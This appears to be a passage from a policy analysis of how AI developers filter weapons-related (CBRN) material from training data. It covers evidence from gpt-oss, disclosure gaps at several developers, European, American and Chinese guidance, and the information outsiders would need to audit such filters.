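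The evidence is too weak to conclude that the CBRN filter was ineffective. The difference in training data that Wallace and colleagues describe is the halving of a dataset, so their comparison can't isolate what the filter did. They also compared two different models, not two versions of one, so other differences in training could have hidden an effect. Halving a dataset probably wouldn't do much anyway, since filtering had little effect when Roland and colleagues let half of the relevant text through.

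Casper and colleagues had some reason for their reading, because Wallace and colleagues themselves concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins". The OpenAI team also saw a possible benefit in that if gpt-oss lost little from having less biology text, someone who trained it on more might gain little. That reasoning applies to the biology datasets that OpenAI halved, but may not apply to the more hazardous material that the CBRN filter was meant to catch.

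O'Brien and colleagues give OpenAI's gpt-oss as an example of a model whose developer reports filtering for safety, and point out that no such developer had described its method, the amount of data it removed or a precise measure of the effect. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's filter discarded a thousand documents or a hundred million, or how much effort went into it. A weak result might mean that filtering fails in large models, or only that this filter was poor, so gpt-oss is weak evidence about filtering in general.

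METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed how OpenAI tested whether a malicious actor could make gpt-oss more dangerous through further training, but its published account does not assess the data filter. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine.

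OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss did not depend on the filter either. The company judged that the model stayed below OpenAI's threshold for high biological risk even after further training designed to bring out dangerous abilities. It also found that at least one existing open-weight model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests.

### What other developers report

A developer can report filtering "harmful content" without having removed anything about weapons. Reflection used that phrase in the summary of its November 2026 technical report on Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. According to the report's section on safety filtering, Reflection removed duplicates, personal information and "not safe for work" material, which usually means sexual or graphic content. Reflection does not list weapons-related text among these categories, and it leaves "tailored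 proactive detection for individual harms" to future training runs.

Reflection describes its quality filtering in far more detail than its safety filtering. It began with 245 billion web pages and had 97 billion left after removing exact duplicates. It then separated out the mathematics, code and science, because standard quality filters would have discarded 80% to 88% of the technical web text it wanted to keep. That text came to about 1.8 trillion tokens, or 13% of all the distinct text in the training data. The paragraph on safety filtering gives no figures. Because Reflection published figures for other parts of its filtering, commercial secrecy does not fully explain why it gave none for safety.

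The quality filtering also matters for safety, because a process designed to recover technical text that other filters discard will presumably also recover some hazardous technical text, unless a separate filter removes it.

Amazon's published safety measures mostly concern steps other than filtering training data. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* sets a threshold for CBRN abilities and commits the company to safeguards for any model that crosses it. The *Generative AI Development Disclosure* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes expert testing for CBRN abilities and mentions that safeguards may include filtering a model's output. In Amazon Science's *Building trust into AI*, an Amazon scientist says the company adds datasets at pretraining to teach principles of safety, security and fairness. Outsiders can't tell from these measures whether Amazon removed hazardous text.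 Output filters also offer little protection for an open-weight model such as Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, because anyone running the model on their own computers can switch the filters off.

General transparency ratings don't necessarily show what a developer filtered out. Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*, part of a university project that scores AI developers on disclosure, gives Amazon a point for stating how it acquired its training data. A developer can earn that point by listing licensed, public and synthetic data without mentioning what it discarded. AIAL's *Amazon Nova 2* reports that reviewers could not find any public summary of the training data for Amazon's Nova 2 model.

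The Chinese company Z.AI, which develops the open-weight GLM models, worked with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, to publish advice on filtering. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call filtering one of the most durable defences. In describing the GLM-5.3 release, they report that vetted security partners tested the model first and that Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations, but they do not say what Z.AI removed from the training data.

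Developers of biological models have been more specific about what they filter out. The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open, for example, named the kinds of viral data they excluded. Maiwald and colleagues call filtering the "safeguard of choice" for biological models.

### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, and developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with its rules on general-purpose AI (models that can perform many different tasks). The code lists filtering training data as one example of a safety measure, so a developer that signs it may choose others.

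The strictest obligations apply to models with "systemic risk". According to Tse and colleagues, developers must evaluate these models, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, even if they release the models under an open licence. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the code's safety chapter, also addresses potential catastrophic risks from developing and deploying a model. Because the obligations and the template both concern what the finished model might do, a developer can take account of context, such as who will use the model and how it will be released, but has to work out for itself which documents contribute to the risk. The code has no rule for documents that become hazardous only in combination.

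The code also treats anyone who significantly alters a model's capabilities or systemic risk as its "provider," with a provider's duties. A company that trained a filtered model on the omitted subject might therefore have to do its own assessment of the result. This could make legitimate companies more careful, but it would hardly deter someone who planned to break the law.

### American guidance on misuse

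No American export rule requires developers to filter training data before they publish a model's weights, and the federal guidance on misuse is voluntary. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is the second public draft of that guidance, also known as NIST AI 800-1. The first draft, from 2024, listed filtering training data as an example safeguard, according to BABL AI's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024). BABL AI updated that article in March 2026 to say that the guide was still an active initiative as of August 2025.

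In its second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute states that misuse risks "are not a function of the model alone", because they also depend on attackers' motives and resources and on society's defences. It considers only the additional risk that a model introduces, which is close to the idea of uplift. It also notes that causing serious harm often requires a chain of tasks, and that a model may help with only some of them. Existing controls on physical materials may matter more than any information the model contains.

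This is sensible advice for assessing a whole model but hard to apply to a single document. A developer can't calculate how much one virology paper adds to an attacker's chances, given everything else the attacker would need. The institute acknowledges that some developers may lack access to the necessary experts, partly because information about certain weapons risks is closely guarded. Those developers would also struggle to label training examples for a filter.

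### Chinese guidance and standards

The first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, available in English as SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), calls for developers to exclude sensitive data on high-risk fields, such as nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, from their training data. The framework comes from TC260, which Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe as the country's most influential AI standards body. AGORA, a database of AI policies, describes the framework in its entry *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* as a set of principles and guidelines, so it is advice rather than law.

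Naming fields gives developers a clearer starting point than naming a risk, but they must still decide where to draw the line between biology and biological weapons. It also doesn't account for a document's readers or the other documents in the corpus. Sheehan and Singer say the second version, published in September 2025, reflects growing concern about the abuse of open-source models. TC260 published a third version in September 2026.

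China also has a national standard specifically for training data, SAMR's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "GB/T" in its number means it is recommended, not mandatory. It has separate requirements for collecting, processing and using pretraining data.

The standard's idea of safety appears to cover much more than weapons. The draft translated in CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* covers physical safety and disinformation, but also content that criticises Communist Party rule or portrays China unfavourably. Ball and Hackemann worry about this overlap. If a company said it followed the standard, an outsider still would not know how much of its filtering had to do with weapons.

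### Judging one release at a time

Official guidance and developers' reports often assess a model by the risk it adds beyond what is already available. OpenAI assessed gpt-oss this way. Reflection did the same for Beam and judged that it would not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, even if each looks acceptable on its own.

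Comparing each new open-weight model only with the latest competitor resembles judging documents separately. If each model helps an attacker slightly more than the last, every release could pass even though the final model is far more dangerous than the first. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically check whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. The comparison also weakens the incentive to filter, because a developer can argue that removing a subject achieves little while a competitor's unfiltered model is available.

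In their framework, Tse and colleagues acknowledge the uncertainty about combinations. They note that research has not established which training content leads to which abilities, and they advise developers to use filtering alongside other safeguards.

### What outsiders would need to know

O'Brien and colleagues say the missing information is the method, the amount removed and the measured effect. Casper and colleagues add the computing power used for filtering. A definition of the filter's target would also help because, as Beam shows, the phrase "harmful content" may reveal little about it.

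The definition would show whether a developer had tried to remove weapons-related text. The amount of text removed and the computing power spent would roughly indicate how thorough the attempt was, though removing a large amount could also mean that the filter was imprecise. Only the measured effect would show whether the model had learned less.

Measuring the effect of filtering properly requires a matching model trained on unfiltered data, which would be very expensive at full size. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours of computing on high-end AI chips. The smaller gpt-oss-20b took slightly more than a tenth of that, so OpenAI could have trained an unfiltered version of it for about a tenth of what the larger model cost.

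Some developers already make such comparisons for other purposes. Reflection tested proposed changes to Beam's training data on a series of smaller models, with about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters (the ones a model uses for each token). It then calculated how much computation its standard recipe would have needed to reach the same loss, much as Rathi and Radford did to measure filtering. A developer with such a system could publish a similar figure for its hazard filter. The figure would probably understate the filter's effect on the full-sized model, because filtering has had less effect in small models.

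Outsiders would also need a way to check what a developer reports. The American draft includes disclosure of how developers manage misuse risk among its seven objectives and gives independent evaluators a role in auditing developers. Tse and colleagues suggest giving auditors full access before release. The independence of a review also depends on its terms. For METR's review of gpt-oss, OpenAI set the scope, had to approve the published account and asked METR to remove a reference to an unpublished draft, although METR reports that its conclusions did not change.

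An auditor assessing a filter would need confidential access to samples of the documents it removed and those it kept. Developers could include the share of data removed, the cost of filtering and the results on proxy tests in an ordinary model card, because these are much less sensitive.
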